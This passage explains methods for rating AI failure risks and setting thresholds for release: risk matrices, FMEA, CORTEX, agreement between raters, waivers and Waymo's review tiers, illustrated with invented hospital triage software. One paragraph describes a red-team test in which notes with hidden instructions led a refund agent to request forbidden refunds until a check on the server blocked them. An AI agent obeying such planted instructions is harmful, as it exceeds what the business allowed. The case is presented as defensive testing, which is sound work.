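4. Doctors expect the delay to cause lasting injury to 1 in 5 of those patients, or 3 people a year.

Every step of this estimate can be wrong. Nurses may skip the reading more often when a patient is very ill, which would raise the exposure. Three failures in 100 tests are consistent with a failure rate of up to 7.6%, and the doctors may think the injured share could be from 1 in 20 to 1 in 3. The estimate then runs from about 1 to 13 injuries a year. The rating should include that range, because a reviewer who sees only "3 injuries a year" cannot tell whether the figure is a measurement or a guess.

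Safeguards are easy to overrate. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), which rates the flaws of AI benchmarks, gives every flaw a starting likelihood of 1.0 and lowers it only for mitigations the benchmark's makers have implemented. The hospital could likewise give the nurses' checks no credit until a rehearsal shows that they work. Bengio and colleagues warn that a risk is not necessarily low just because a red team found no sign of it, so reviewers should record its likelihood as "unknown".

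The EU's AI Act also defines risk in terms of the probability and severity of harm. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for frontier developers, refers to this definition. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers who follow the code use their test findings to estimate both probability and severity for each risk they have identified.

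### Matrices, expected harm and priority numbers

A risk matrix is a table with levels of likelihood on one side and levels of severity on the other. Reviewers find the row and column that fit a failure and read its rating from the cell where they meet. In this invented matrix, likelihood is the chance that the failure happens in a year.

| Likelihood | Minor (1 person harmed) | Moderate (2 to 9 people) | Major (10 or more people) |
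|---|---|---|---|
| High (10% or more) | Medium | High | High |
| Medium (1% to 10%) | Low | Medium | High |
| Low (below 1%) | Low | Low | Medium |

Reviewers who have numbers can calculate the expected harm instead:

expected harm = probability × number of people harmed

Reviewers multiply how many times a year they expect a failure to happen by the harm it would cause each time. The result is the average harm per year over a very long period. If a failure can end in several ways, they do this for each outcome and add up the results.

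Engineers often use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which they go through a design part by part and give each failure a risk priority number:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detectability

Teams usually score each factor from 1 to 10, and a high detectability score means that the failure is hard to notice. If the blood pressure failure scores 9 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 7 for detectability, its risk priority number is 9 × 4 × 7 = 252, out of a possible 1,000.

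Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, objects that these scores are only ranks, so multiplying them has no mathematical meaning. A severity of 8 is not necessarily twice as bad as a severity of 4, just as the runner who finishes fourth need not take twice as long as the one who finishes second.

He also asks why a hazard should count as less serious because people can detect it. A rare failure that kills a patient but is easy to notice might score 10 × 3 × 2 = 60. A slow screen that annoys the nurses every day might score 3 × 8 × 3 = 72 and be fixed first. Noticing a failure helps only if somebody can still prevent the harm, in which case reviewers can rate the harm as less likely.

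Carmakers use a related method under the safety standard ISO 26262. They rank a hazard's severity, the exposure to it and the driver's ability to control it, then add up the ranks to determine how strict the safety requirements must be. The exposure rank can depend on whether a situation arises "a few times a year" or "once a month", and the standard's examples leave the boundary unclear. According to Krisper, moving a borderline hazard from the strictest level to the one below can halve the development effort, so a manufacturer has a reason to argue for the lower rank.

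At least one AI company has adopted a similar score, which multiplies likelihood, severity and observability to rate each hazard from 1 to 64. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the company 0% for defining its method precisely, because the company does not explain how it scores each of the three factors.

### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

In a mathematical analysis, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) found that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for instance less than 10%. Rating three invented risks with the matrix above shows some of the problems.

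| Risk | Probability | People harmed | Expected harm | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9% | 100 | 0.9 | Medium |
| B | 1.1% | 2 | 0.022 | Medium |
| C | 11% | 2 | 0.22 | High |

A and B get the same rating, although A's expected harm is about 41 times as large. Cox calls this range compression. C gets a higher rating than A, although its expected harm is a quarter of A's. If A's probability rose from 0.9% to 1.1%, its rating would rise to "high", although its expected harm would grow by less than a quarter.

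Redrawing the borders between levels would fix these three cases but create similar ones elsewhere, because every level covers a range, and some ranges are enormous. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts using a scale on which "substantial" physical harm ends at 99 casualties and the next level, "severe", extends to a million deaths.

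Official scales can also reverse rankings. Krisper repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks rated under an American military standard. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. The weekly leak gets the higher rating because each spill is larger, but the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week.

Cox's most serious finding is that matrices can be "worse than useless" when severe failures are rare and mild ones are common. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain his reasoning with a matrix that has only two levels on each side. As an illustration, let severity and frequency both run from 0 to 1, with the border between low and high at 0.5, and let every failure follow this rule:

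frequency = 0.75 − severity

A failure with a severity of 0.4 and a frequency of 0.35 is low on both, so the matrix rates it "low". Its expected harm (severity times frequency) is 0.14. A failure with a severity of 0.6 and a frequency of 0.15 is high on severity and low on frequency, so the matrix rates it "medium", but its expected harm is only 0.09. When frequency falls with severity as in these examples, every "medium" failure has a lower expected harm than every "low" one, and a reviewer would do better choosing between them at random than using the matrix. Vatanpour and colleagues think this pattern is common, because organisations have worked to make the most serious hazards rare.

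Researchers tested whether a risk matrix would rate smaller risks above larger ones, using twelve infections that Canadian patients could catch from blood transfusions. The more severe infections tended to be rarer, with a correlation of −0.81. Risks within the "low" category differed by a factor of 1,000, but the matrix did not rate any of the real infections above a more dangerous one. Such reversals appeared only after the researchers added invented infections that followed the same pattern. They are therefore possible with realistic data, but one set of twelve infections cannot show how common they are.

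### Where a matrix is still useful

Vatanpour and colleagues would keep risk matrices but object to treating a matrix's rating as the decision. Staff can learn to use a matrix quickly, and filling it in makes them discuss what could go wrong and how well prepared they are. The researchers also have no better tool to offer when nobody knows how often a harm occurs or how bad it would be. Krisper recommends abandoning matrices and instead estimating a range for each quantity and simulating the possible losses.

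The hospital network can use both approaches. It has test results for the blood pressure failure, so replacing "1 to 13 injuries a year" with "medium" would lose information. It has no data on password theft, so an estimate of "between 0.1% and 20% a year" would be as much a guess as "medium", though the range would at least show how little the reviewers know. A matrix is probably good enough for a first sorting of fifty such findings in one afternoon.

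A matrix also works better if each level covers values ten times as large as the one before. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) uses such a scale for likelihood, where 0.1% to 1% is level 6 and 1% to 10% is level 7. If severity has tenfold steps too, reviewers can add the two levels, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original numbers. If severity level 1 covers 1 to 9 people, level 2 covers 10 to 99 and level 3 covers 100 to 999, risk A gets 6 + 3 = 9 and risk B gets 7 + 1 = 8. A now correctly ranks above B, although the one-point gap represents a tenfold difference and the actual difference is fortyfold.

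### Rating by the worst plausible outcome

A patient whom triage software ranks too low may wait an extra hour and be fine, or may die. The typical outcome is just a longer wait, so some reviewers rate the worst plausible outcome instead. This is reasonable when the tests show what the software did but not what happened to the patient, and when the harm would be irreversible.

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) studies VERA-MH, a safety test that applies a similar rule to chatbots. The test rates a chatbot on five dimensions, such as whether it guides a user at risk of suicide towards human help. Each rating is determined by the worst thing the chatbot did on that dimension. A chatbot that discourages someone from seeking help is rated as potentially very harmful on that dimension, even if its other replies were supportive.

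However, almost any mistake in an emergency department could plausibly end in a death. If reviewers give every failure the top severity rating, those ratings won't help them decide what to repair first. They also have to consider how likely the failure is to cause a death, not just how often it occurs. In the blood pressure example, the system misranks 15 patients a year without a nurse noticing. If 1 in 50 of them dies as a result, the failure causes 0.3 deaths a year, or about one every three years. A reviewer who wrote "death, 15 times a year" would overstate the risk fiftyfold.

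### What a CORTEX score means

Some methods combine many judgements into a single score. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) defines 29 groups of AI weaknesses from reports of more than 1,200 incidents and gives each group a score between 0 and 1.

The calculation starts with a likelihood L and an impact I, each of which can be at most 5. A curve turns their product into a number U:

U = 1 − e^(−3 × L × I / 25)

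The score is then a weighted sum:

score = 0.35 U + 0.15 C + 0.15 G + 0.10 T + 0.10 E + 0.15 R

C stands for the sensitivity of the setting, G for the level of oversight expected, T for technical exposure, E for exposure to the public, and R for the risk left after safeguards.

A general-purpose chatbot scores 0.543 for "human-AI escalation failures", such as not requesting human review when it is needed. A likelihood of 1 and an impact of 3 give a U of 0.302, which adds 0.106 to the score. The other 0.4375 comes from C, G, T, E and R, which are the same for all 29 of the chatbot's weaknesses. About four-fifths of the score therefore reflects the chatbot and its setting rather than the failure.

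On the CORTEX scale, 0.543 counts as "moderate". Muhammad and colleagues derive the likelihood used in this score by ranking weaknesses by their number of reported incidents, without dividing by how often people use the systems. The score therefore doesn't mean that the chatbot has a 54.3% chance of failing, and a failure that makes the news can rank above a more common one that nobody notices. The ranking also gives "feedback loop abuse" a likelihood of 0, although the researchers list three incidents of it. Multiplying its impact of 4 by that likelihood gives 0, a danger that Krisper points out for any scale that includes zero.

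The fixed part also narrows the range of possible scores. For this chatbot, a failure with zero likelihood scores 0.438, and one with maximum likelihood and impact scores 0.770. The "critical" level starts at 0.85, so even a very common and deadly failure of the chatbot can't reach it. For a diagnostic assistant in healthcare, the recommended settings alone add up to 0.5625, so a failure with zero likelihood would score higher than the chatbot's escalation failures.

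The curve dampens the most serious combinations, although Muhammad and colleagues want it to amplify them. Raising L × I from 0 to 5 adds 0.451 to U, while raising it from 20 to 25 adds only 0.041. An organisation can choose a different curve and weights, but a vendor could choose weights that favour its product.

To account for uncertainty, the researchers recalculated the score for each of ten weaknesses 1,000 times, varying the likelihood and impact by up to 10% and the other inputs slightly. In 90% of the runs, the escalation failures scored below about 0.556. Small changes to the inputs therefore hardly affect the score, but the inputs themselves could still be wrong. If the likelihood should have been 4 instead of 1, the score would be 0.705, which counts as "high" and is far outside the simulated range. The simulation cannot reveal an error of that size because it assumes the original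 inputs are nearly correct.

### How far expert raters agree

Most ratings depend on somebody's judgement, and experts with the same training can disagree widely. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists use the same instructions to rate 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health on eight aspects of safety and quality. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if raters agree perfectly and close to 0 if their ratings barely depend on which reply they are rating. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the 0.40 that researchers usually regard as the minimum.

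The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm, where mistakes are most dangerous. Some were consistently stricter than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, they attributed their ratings to different clinical philosophies, such as putting safety first or keeping the user engaged. Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging such ratings produces "arithmetic compromises" and that adding more raters would not resolve the disagreement.

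Bentley and colleagues found much better agreement on a similar subject. Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users, with three clinicians rating each conversation. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. All three clinicians gave the same rating in about 75% of conversations.

Their rating form may explain some of the difference. It had 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot asked a direct question about suicidal thoughts, and the clinicians trained with it beforehand and received feedback during the study. The psychiatrists also had a shared rubric, so written instructions alone are not enough. The studies also differed in conversation length and the measure of agreement, among other things. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company behind the test, and may have shared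 its habits. The hospital could ask raters narrow questions and let them practise, but their ratings can all agree even when the form leaves out an important harm.

Experts may also disagree most about borderline cases in the middle of a scale, where one point can change the decision. Saeri and colleagues asked their panel how vulnerable groups such as AI users and developers are to 24 AI risks. They counted a consensus when 90% of the answers were within one point of the median on a five-point scale. The experts reached one in 81% of the cases with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but in only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". This was despite a more lenient rule in the middle of the scale, where three possible answers were within one point of the median, compared with two at the end. The experts were judging society as a whole, so reviewers of a single product might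 agree more often.

The hospital should have at least two people rate each failure separately and record both ratings before discussing them. If one doctor rates a failure 5 and another rates it 1, the average of 3 matches neither opinion and hides that one of them considers the failure extremely serious.

### How an average can hide an intolerable failure

Averaging across failures causes a similar problem, because testing software more thoroughly can make it look safer. If the software has nine trivial failure modes rated 1 and one deadly one rated 5, the average is 1.4. If the testers then find ten more trivial ones, the average falls to 1.2.

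Two risks with similar average severity scores can differ widely in their estimated chance of catastrophe. In Saeri and colleagues' study, experts gave "dangerous capabilities" of AI systems a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5 and "false information" 3.44. But on average they gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, compared with 12.8% for false information. These percentages are the experts' beliefs, not measured frequencies. The researchers could report them only because they asked for a probability for each level of severity, and a hospital could ask its doctors to do the same.

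Expected harm is an average, so it can be the same for very different risks. A one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people has an expected harm of one death, the same as a failure that is certain to kill one person. Reviewers may still refuse to accept the first risk, whatever the benefits, because a society could not recover from a million deaths as it could from one.

One remedy is to check each failure mode separately, so that low scores elsewhere cannot offset an intolerable risk. But reviewers who look only at the worst failure will miss harm that accumulates. Fifty failure modes that each injure one patient a year injure fifty a year in total, even if each is rated "low", and a matrix has no rule for adding ratings. Reviewers therefore also have to check the total risk, as Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires.

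## How ratings decide between proceeding, mitigating and escalating

Once the reviewers have rated each failure mode and the total risk, they have to decide what happens to the software. The hospital network can write down its rule before anyone runs a test:

- Proceed if the upper bound on the failure rate is at or below the limit and no blocking failure is open.
- Mitigate if the risk is above the limit, or a blocking failure is open, and engineers can repair the cause.
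- Escalate if the evidence cannot settle whether the risk is above the limit, if nobody can repair the cause, or if the possible harm is more than the reviewers may accept on their own authority.

A blocking failure keeps the software out of use no matter how good its other results are. Suppose a red-teamer with a stolen password could change patients' ranks without anyone noticing. A clean test on 30,000 past patients would not make this less serious, because that test did not cover tampering by an intruder.

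Many findings have only a level from a risk matrix. For these, the network can decide in advance that "high" blocks the release, "medium" needs a repair or a signed acceptance of the risk, and "unknown" goes to a higher authority. A matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one, so reviewers should use a measured rate wherever they have one.

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a similar rule with five outcomes: deploy, restrict, escalate, remediate and stop. Reviewers break the case for a system into claims, such as "the server rejects any refund above the limit". They mark a claim about a failure rate as supported only if the upper bound on that rate is at or below a threshold they fixed before the test. If there is too little evidence, they mark the claim as unresolved, and a system must not be fully deployed while any claim about serious harm is unresolved. Srivastava has applied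 the method only to an invented customer-service agent that pays refunds, and nobody has tested whether it leads to better decisions.

### Deriving a limit from costs

The network's limit came from its doctors' and managers' judgement, but a limit can also come from costs. Let B be the benefit of using the software for one patient, H the harm of one failure in the same units, and p the probability of a failure. The average gain per patient is B − p × H, which is positive only if:

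p < B / H

Suppose the software saves $2 of a nurse's time per patient, and the network values the harm to a misranked urgent patient at $20,000 on average, since most only wait longer but a few die. The limit on p is then 2/20,000, or 1 in 10,000. Nobody knows p exactly, so the network should compare this limit with the upper bound on p.

The formula counts every failure as a new harm, although nurses make the same mistake. If they make it with probability q, the software adds harm only when p is greater than q, and the limit becomes q + B/H. If nurses misrank 100 urgent patients a year, q is 1 in 2,000 and the limit rises to 6 in 10,000, or 120 patients a year. The network's limit of 20 could then keep out software that makes half as many mistakes as the nurses. But the network can use the higher limit only if it has measured q.

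Neither version accounts for who bears the harm. At the original limit, the network saves $400,000 a year and 20 patients suffer harm valued at $400,000 in total. The formula treats this as breaking even, though the injured patients get none of the savings and never agreed to the exchange. The limit also depends on the dollar value assigned to each injury, and halving that value to $10,000 would double the limit.

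Because the formula uses an average, it also treats 20 separate mistakes in a year the same as one server fault that misranks 20 patients in an hour. Srivastava therefore asks for a separate check against a severe but plausible scenario, and does not let any benefit outweigh a harm that the organisation has prohibited outright.

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, argue that choosing an acceptable failure probability is a value judgement and should be kept separate from testing. They propose that a public authority set this limit and the range of inputs it applies to. A statistical tool would then calculate an upper bound on the system's failure probability, and the system would get a certificate only if that bound did not exceed the limit. Their model is aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours.

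They offer a proof of concept on an automatic braking system. Their tool makes small random changes to inputs that the system classified correctly and estimates how often the answer becomes wrong. In the hospital, it could estimate how often a slightly wrong reading makes a correct rank wrong, but it would not count patients whom the software misranks when every reading is accurate. A certificate of this kind would therefore cover only part of the network's limit.

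### Three results for the hospital software

The table applies the three-way rule to three possible test results, assuming that no other blocking failure is open.

| Test result | Upper bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| No failures in 30,000 cases | Just under 1 in 10,000 | Proceed |
| No failures in 3,000 cases | 1 in 1,000 | Escalate |
| 12 failures in 3,000 cases, all in patients with no blood pressure reading | About 1 in 150 | Mitigate |

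The software narrowly passes with 30,000 failure-free cases, since the limit requires 29,956. A single failure would have raised the upper bound on the failure rate to 1.6 in 10,000 and changed the decision, even though one failure in 30,000 is a third of the permitted rate.

After 3,000 cases without a failure, the reviewers have nothing to repair. The software may be excellent, but the result is also consistent with a risk ten times the permitted limit. They cannot approve the software without ignoring that limit, so they escalate the decision.

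Twelve failures in 3,000 is 1 in 250, or 40 times the limit. Chance cannot explain a gap that large, since even the lowest rate that fits the result at 95% confidence is about 1 in 430. More testing would not show that the software meets the limit, but the failures share a cause that engineers can probably repair.

The repair alone would not justify a release. Suppose 150 of the 3,000 patients had no reading. The other 2,850 had no failures, which puts the upper bound on the failure rate for patients like them at about 1 in 950. Even a perfect repair would therefore leave the network with too few cases to decide, roughly as the second result did.

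### Releasing the software to some patients

When the evidence is insufficient, the higher authority can refuse, order more tests or allow a restricted release, in which the software handles a limited number or kind of patients under stated conditions. Suppose the authority lets the software rank 20,000 patients after 3,000 cases without a failure. If the error rate is at its upper bound of 1 in 1,000, the software would be expected to misrank 20 urgent patients, the number the network agreed to accept in a year.

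The cap limits the network's total failures but doesn't reduce the risk to each patient. Each of the 20,000 patients may bear ten times the agreed risk, while everyone else bears none of it. Twenty is also only the average number of failures. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of 28 or more would be about 5%.

For serious harms, Srivastava requires more than a cap on numbers. The organisation must also name a safeguard outside the model that stops the failure from reaching people, and have evidence that it works. In the hospital, this could be a doctor who re-examines every patient the software ranks as non-urgent. If doctors catch at least 90% of the wrong rankings, the risk per patient falls to at most 1 in 10,000, and the expected number of unnoticed misrankings falls from 20 to at most 2.

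The network can measure how often doctors miss wrong ranks by planting some during a rehearsal. If the doctors catch all 29 planted errors, the upper bound on the share they miss is just under 10%, at 95% confidence. The combined claim relies on two bounds with 95% confidence each, so its guaranteed confidence is only 90%. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones.

Another kind of restriction lets an AI agent handle the cases it is confident about and sends the rest to a person. *READY or Not* (2026) fixed the confidence cutoff first and then tested it on held-out cases. An agent qualified only if the 95% lower bound on its reliability reached the target. Gemini 3.1 Pro could qualify only by sending every case to a person, which automated nothing. The results also depend on an assumed figure for the human reviewers' reliability.

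A restricted release also produces evidence, though less than the network might expect. If the software ranked 20,000 patients without a failure, the total would be 23,000 clean cases and the upper bound on the failure rate would be 1.3 in 10,000, still above the limit. The network would have to plan for 27,000 patients from the start. It would also have to count every wrong rank, including those the doctors corrected. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) warns of this problem with AI agents that are given independence after people approve a run of their actions. The run bounds the failure rate with a reviewer present, but the operator needs the rate without one.

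A shadow test of 27,000 patients would supply the same evidence about the software's ranks in about seven weeks, without exposing any patient to a wrong rank. A restricted release is therefore hard to justify if its only purpose is to collect cases. It makes more sense if the network needs to learn how nurses and patients respond to the software.

Whoever approves a restricted release has to define its limits. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, which gives hospitals guidance on AI heart tests, recommends approving a definition of the intended use, eligible patients and prohibited uses before deployment. For the triage software, the approval could cover adults at one hospital for three months and forbid staff to send anyone home based on the software's ranking.

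### Repairing and retesting

For the 12 failures in patients with no blood pressure reading, the repair loop has four steps.

1. Fix the cause. Engineers change the software so that it calls a nurse when the reading is missing, instead of filling in a normal value.
2. Test the repair on fresh patients with no reading. The old failure rate in this group was 12 in 150, or 8%. If the repair had done nothing, 60 new patients would have less than a 1% chance of producing no failures, so even a small test can expose a useless repair.
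3. Look for new failures. If 1 patient in 20 has no reading, the software will call a nurse about 27 times a day. A busy nurse may type in an invented normal value to get rid of the message, and the old failure would return in a form that is harder to detect.
4. Rate the software again. The network needs 30,000 fresh, clean cases for the whole system, because the earlier ones came from a version that no longer exists.

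The test cases have to be new because engineers who know the 12 failures can correct the system's results for those patients without fixing the cause. Amsterdam's repair of Smart Check nearly removed one bias from the test results, but a different bias appeared in the pilot.

Repeating the loop also makes software more likely to pass by chance. Software with a failure rate just above the limit has about a 5% chance of completing 30,000 cases without a failure. If engineers make five ineffective repairs and run the full test after each, the chance of at least one pass is 23%. A network that wants to allow five attempts could require 99% confidence each time, which takes about 46,000 clean cases. At the least, it should record how many attempts the software needed.

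*Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* (Catapang, 2026) proposes gates that run automatically whenever developers try to move a system to its next stage. A failed gate blocks the move, and a reviewer may approve the release only after the repaired system passes that gate. Srivastava treats every repair as a new claim that needs its own evidence, and requires someone outside the repair team to check the repair where the possible harm is serious.

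Srivastava's hypothetical refund agent shows how a safeguard can contain a failure that engineers have not removed. Notes with hidden instructions led the agent to request a forbidden refund in 3 of 20 tests. Engineers added a check on the company's server that rejects such requests whatever the agent writes. In the retest, the agent still made forbidden requests, but none of 60 went through. The agent then got a restricted release covering only 5% of customer requests for 30 days, because there was still no evidence from realistic use that it never completes an unauthorised refund.

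Retesting everything after every change would be expensive, so Srivastava grades the response by the size of the change and by how much the old evidence depends on the changed part. A small patch to a critical part requires a review, a minor change requires a retest, and a major change invalidates the old evidence. The method does not cover many small patches that add up to a major change. A hospital whose vendor sends an update every few weeks would need its own limit on how many updates it accepts before a full retest.

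### Blocking rules and offsetting rules

Under a blocking rule, one failed check stops the release. Catapang's design has three gates at each stage, covering measured performance, legal and procedural requirements, and environmental impact. A system that passes on accuracy and fairness can still be blocked because of its projected carbon emissions. Catapang has planned an evaluation of the design but has not yet carried it out.

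Blocking rules protect people from a serious weakness that good results elsewhere would hide, but they also stop some good systems. If a system has to pass 20 independent checks, and each wrongly fails a good system 5% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one check will block a good system. Every extra check raises that chance, so a network should reserve blocking power for failures that justify a refusal.

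An offsetting rule combines the results into one score, so strengths make up for weaknesses. This is reasonable when the same people gain and lose, for example if patients wait slightly longer for a more accurate rank. It is much harder to defend when the software saves time for most patients but endangers those who arrive without a blood pressure reading.

*When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) combines the two kinds of rule. Its protocol, from a research laboratory at the bank Santander, helps a company decide whether to automate a job. It scores four risks from 0 to 1: loss of expertise, loss of resilience, exposure to regulation and loss of trust. The company first checks that automation would bring a net benefit of at least 15%. Each risk must then score below 0.70, and finally the weighted average must be below 0.60.

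A job that scores 0.65 on all four risks passes each separate check but fails on the weighted average, so the company keeps a person to supervise the AI. The average therefore catches moderate risks that add up, but a low score on one risk can still offset high scores on the others. The weights are 0.30, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.15, so a job that scores 0.69 on the first three risks and 0 on trust has an average of 0.59 and passes. This job passes with three borderline risks, although Rodríguez Arias and colleagues intended the average to flag jobs with two or more.

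The protocol has so far been applied only to simplified examples. A comparison with past automation decisions is under way but has no results yet.

The hospital network could use the same structure without the scores. It could block the release for any unresolved failure that is likely to kill someone, and limit the total expected injuries from all other unresolved failures.

### How much depends on the threshold

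A small difference in evidence can change the decision if it moves a rating across a threshold. *Operational AI Deployment Assurance* (2026) found in experiments that small adjustments to thresholds could substantially change whether a system counted as ready for deployment. One failure in 30,000 cases would also reverse the hospital's result.

The number of clean cases needed also depends on the statistical method. The network uses a one-sided bound, which puts the whole 5% chance of error on the side of underestimating the risk. A two-sided interval splits that 5% between underestimating and overestimating, and the software would then need about 36,900 clean cases instead of 30,000. Srivastava uses both methods. In the general explanation, 29 clean trials are enough for a threshold of 10%, but with the two-sided intervals in the refund example, 30 would be too few.

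The rule also has to cover results exactly at the threshold. In one of Catapang's examples, a chatbot recommends refunds to 65% of one group of customers and 55% of another, a gap of 0.1. The rule flags only gaps greater than 0.1, so this one should pass, yet Catapang treats it as a failure.

In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, O'Herlihy and Català (2026) measured the effect of different thresholds on real data. They work for the discussion site Reddit and designed a gate for AI moderation there. The gate lets the AI enforce a community's rules automatically only if enough of its decisions there follow from the written rules and few are ambiguous, meaning that the rules could also justify the opposite decision. Other communities keep human review. Another language model judged each decision. The researchers ran the gate on about 109,000 past decisions in 270 communities, and Reddit has not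 put it into use.

| Decisions that must follow from the rules | Ambiguous decisions allowed | Communities that pass | Unjustified decisions in those communities |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 80% | Up to 20% | 84.7% | 3.08% |
| At least 85% | Up to 15% | 77.4% | 2.76% |
| At least 90% | Up to 15% | 77.4% | 2.76% |
| At least 95% | Up to 10% | 62.7% | 2.36% |

Raising the first threshold from 85% to 90% changed nothing, because the limit on ambiguity had already excluded every community that the higher threshold would have removed. Going from the loosest setting to the strictest excluded more than a fifth of all communities but lowered the rate of unjustified decisions by less than one percentage point. Whether the strictest setting is worthwhile depends on how much human review costs and how much harm a bad decision does.

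O'Herlihy and Català chose the third setting after seeing these results, so they would need to test it on new communities to find out how well it works. They report that it reduces risk by 64.9%, but by their own figures unjustified decisions fall from 5.66% to 2.72%, a reduction of 52%. The gate also compares its thresholds with observed shares rather than with bounds on the true shares. It accepts communities with as few as 25 decisions, and even if all 25 were justified, the true share of unjustified decisions could be as high as 11%, above the gate's 10% limit.

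### Late changes and waivers

After 3,000 error-free cases, the hospital network could pass the software by raising its limit to 1 in 1,000. The software would be no safer, and the network would be accepting up to 200 misranked patients a year instead of 20. The network could also pass the software by switching to a measure on which it scores better. If a system just above the limit has a 5% chance of passing on each of ten independent measures, it has about a 40% chance of passing on at least one.

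Catapang wants developers to register their thresholds before a test for this reason, but warns that they may register lenient ones from the start. Someone also has to review the reasons for each threshold. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to check or update their thresholds when they decide on major investments as well as on deployment. Developers have a stronger reason to want lenient thresholds by the time a system is finished.

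The network may have good reason to change a threshold later. For example, it might learn that its nurses misrank far more patients than expected, which would justify a higher limit. It should then write down the reason, have someone outside the project approve the new limit, and test the software on fresh cases.

A waiver excuses one system from a threshold but leaves the threshold in place. Under Srivastava's rules, every waiver needs a stated reason, a named approver and an expiry date. Without an expiry date, a waiver in effect permanently changes the threshold for that system. Under the same rules, a waiver does not change the status of the evidence. An unresolved claim stays unresolved, so the next reviewer can see that the system was excused and did not pass.

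US federal agencies recently had to apply a gate of this kind to software they were already using. A memorandum from the White House budget office gave them until April 3, 2026 to adopt minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, including testing before deployment, or stop using it. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply, and some did not reply (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The Department of Veterans Affairs said it had complied. It listed 90 high-impact uses in operation and had retired four others or returned them to pre-deployment, so the deadline probably had some effect.

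Other agencies reclassified systems as not high-impact, so the safeguards no longer applied. The Environmental Protection Agency did this with a records system, and the Department of Energy did it with two Microsoft Copilot tools at a national laboratory. These decisions may have been correct, since an office assistant does not necessarily affect anyone's rights or safety. But reclassifying a system so close to a deadline can have the same effect as a waiver without anyone having to justify an exception.

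FedScoop found one waiver in use. The Department of Energy had excused a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review, although it also listed the tool as not high-impact. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had not published an updated list of their AI systems, so outsiders could not tell whether the departments had tested their high-impact systems, waived the tests or missed the deadline.

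## Who approves a release and who can stop it

Under the hospital network's rule, reviewers pass cases they cannot settle to a higher authority, so the network has to decide who that is. It could choose the executive who promised that the software would save money, but she would miss her target if she refused to approve the release. It could instead choose the chief physician, who would have to explain a death in the waiting room but would gain little from shorter queues. The two might reach opposite decisions from the same test results.

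Few outsiders see how a company decides whether to release a high-risk AI system. Waymo, the driverless-car company, has published its process, and its cars have since driven enough miles to reveal some of the problems the process doesn't catch.

### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo set out its release process in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025). The car industry defines safety as the "absence of unreasonable risk", which allows for some residual risk. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company holds a review before it releases safety-relevant software updates, enters new areas or introduces a new vehicle. Reviewers judge each candidate on twelve criteria.

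| Criterion | What the reviewers look at |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have analysed the hazards and dealt with every cause that exceeds its risk target |
| Cybersecurity | How hard an attack would be and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system meets each written requirement, and how risky the unmet ones are |
| Collision avoidance testing | Whether the car avoids crashes that other road users start, compared with a benchmark such as an unimpaired, attentive driver |
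| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | How often the car stops, slows down or gets stranded where it should not |
| Rules of the road | How well the car obeys traffic rules |
| Vulnerable road users | How the car behaves near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity assessment | How the car performs in situations that could badly injure someone, and how often testers still discover new ones |
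| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible harm from each software bug |
| Risk management | Which risks remain above "very low" after mitigation |
| Field safety | Whether staff monitor the cars in service and can suspend the service |

Some of these criteria assess the work of Waymo's staff more than the car's driving. Under system safety, for example, reviewers check how much of the planned analysis the engineers have finished. This is useful to know, but a team can finish all its planned analysis and still miss a hazard.

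For the risk management criterion, staff compare what the car should do with what it did on the road or in simulation, and rate each gap on a matrix of likelihood and severity. A risk that stays above "very low" after mitigation becomes an "escalated issue" with a deadline to resolve it. An escalated issue does not automatically block a release. The right people must review and approve it, but a candidate can apparently then go into service with the risk still above "very low".

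### Three tiers of approval

Three groups inside Waymo share the decision. Each criterion has a methodology owner, the expert responsible for the tests behind it. Above the owners is a steering committee of senior technical and management staff, and above the committee is the Safety Board. They work in this order:

1. Before the review, the owners recommend a target for each criterion. The committee turns these into formal guidance, which the Board approves with or without changes.
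2. Each owner writes a report on how the candidate performed and presents it to the others.
3. The committee weighs the reports together and drafts a recommendation.
4. The Board approves or rejects the release and is accountable for the decision.

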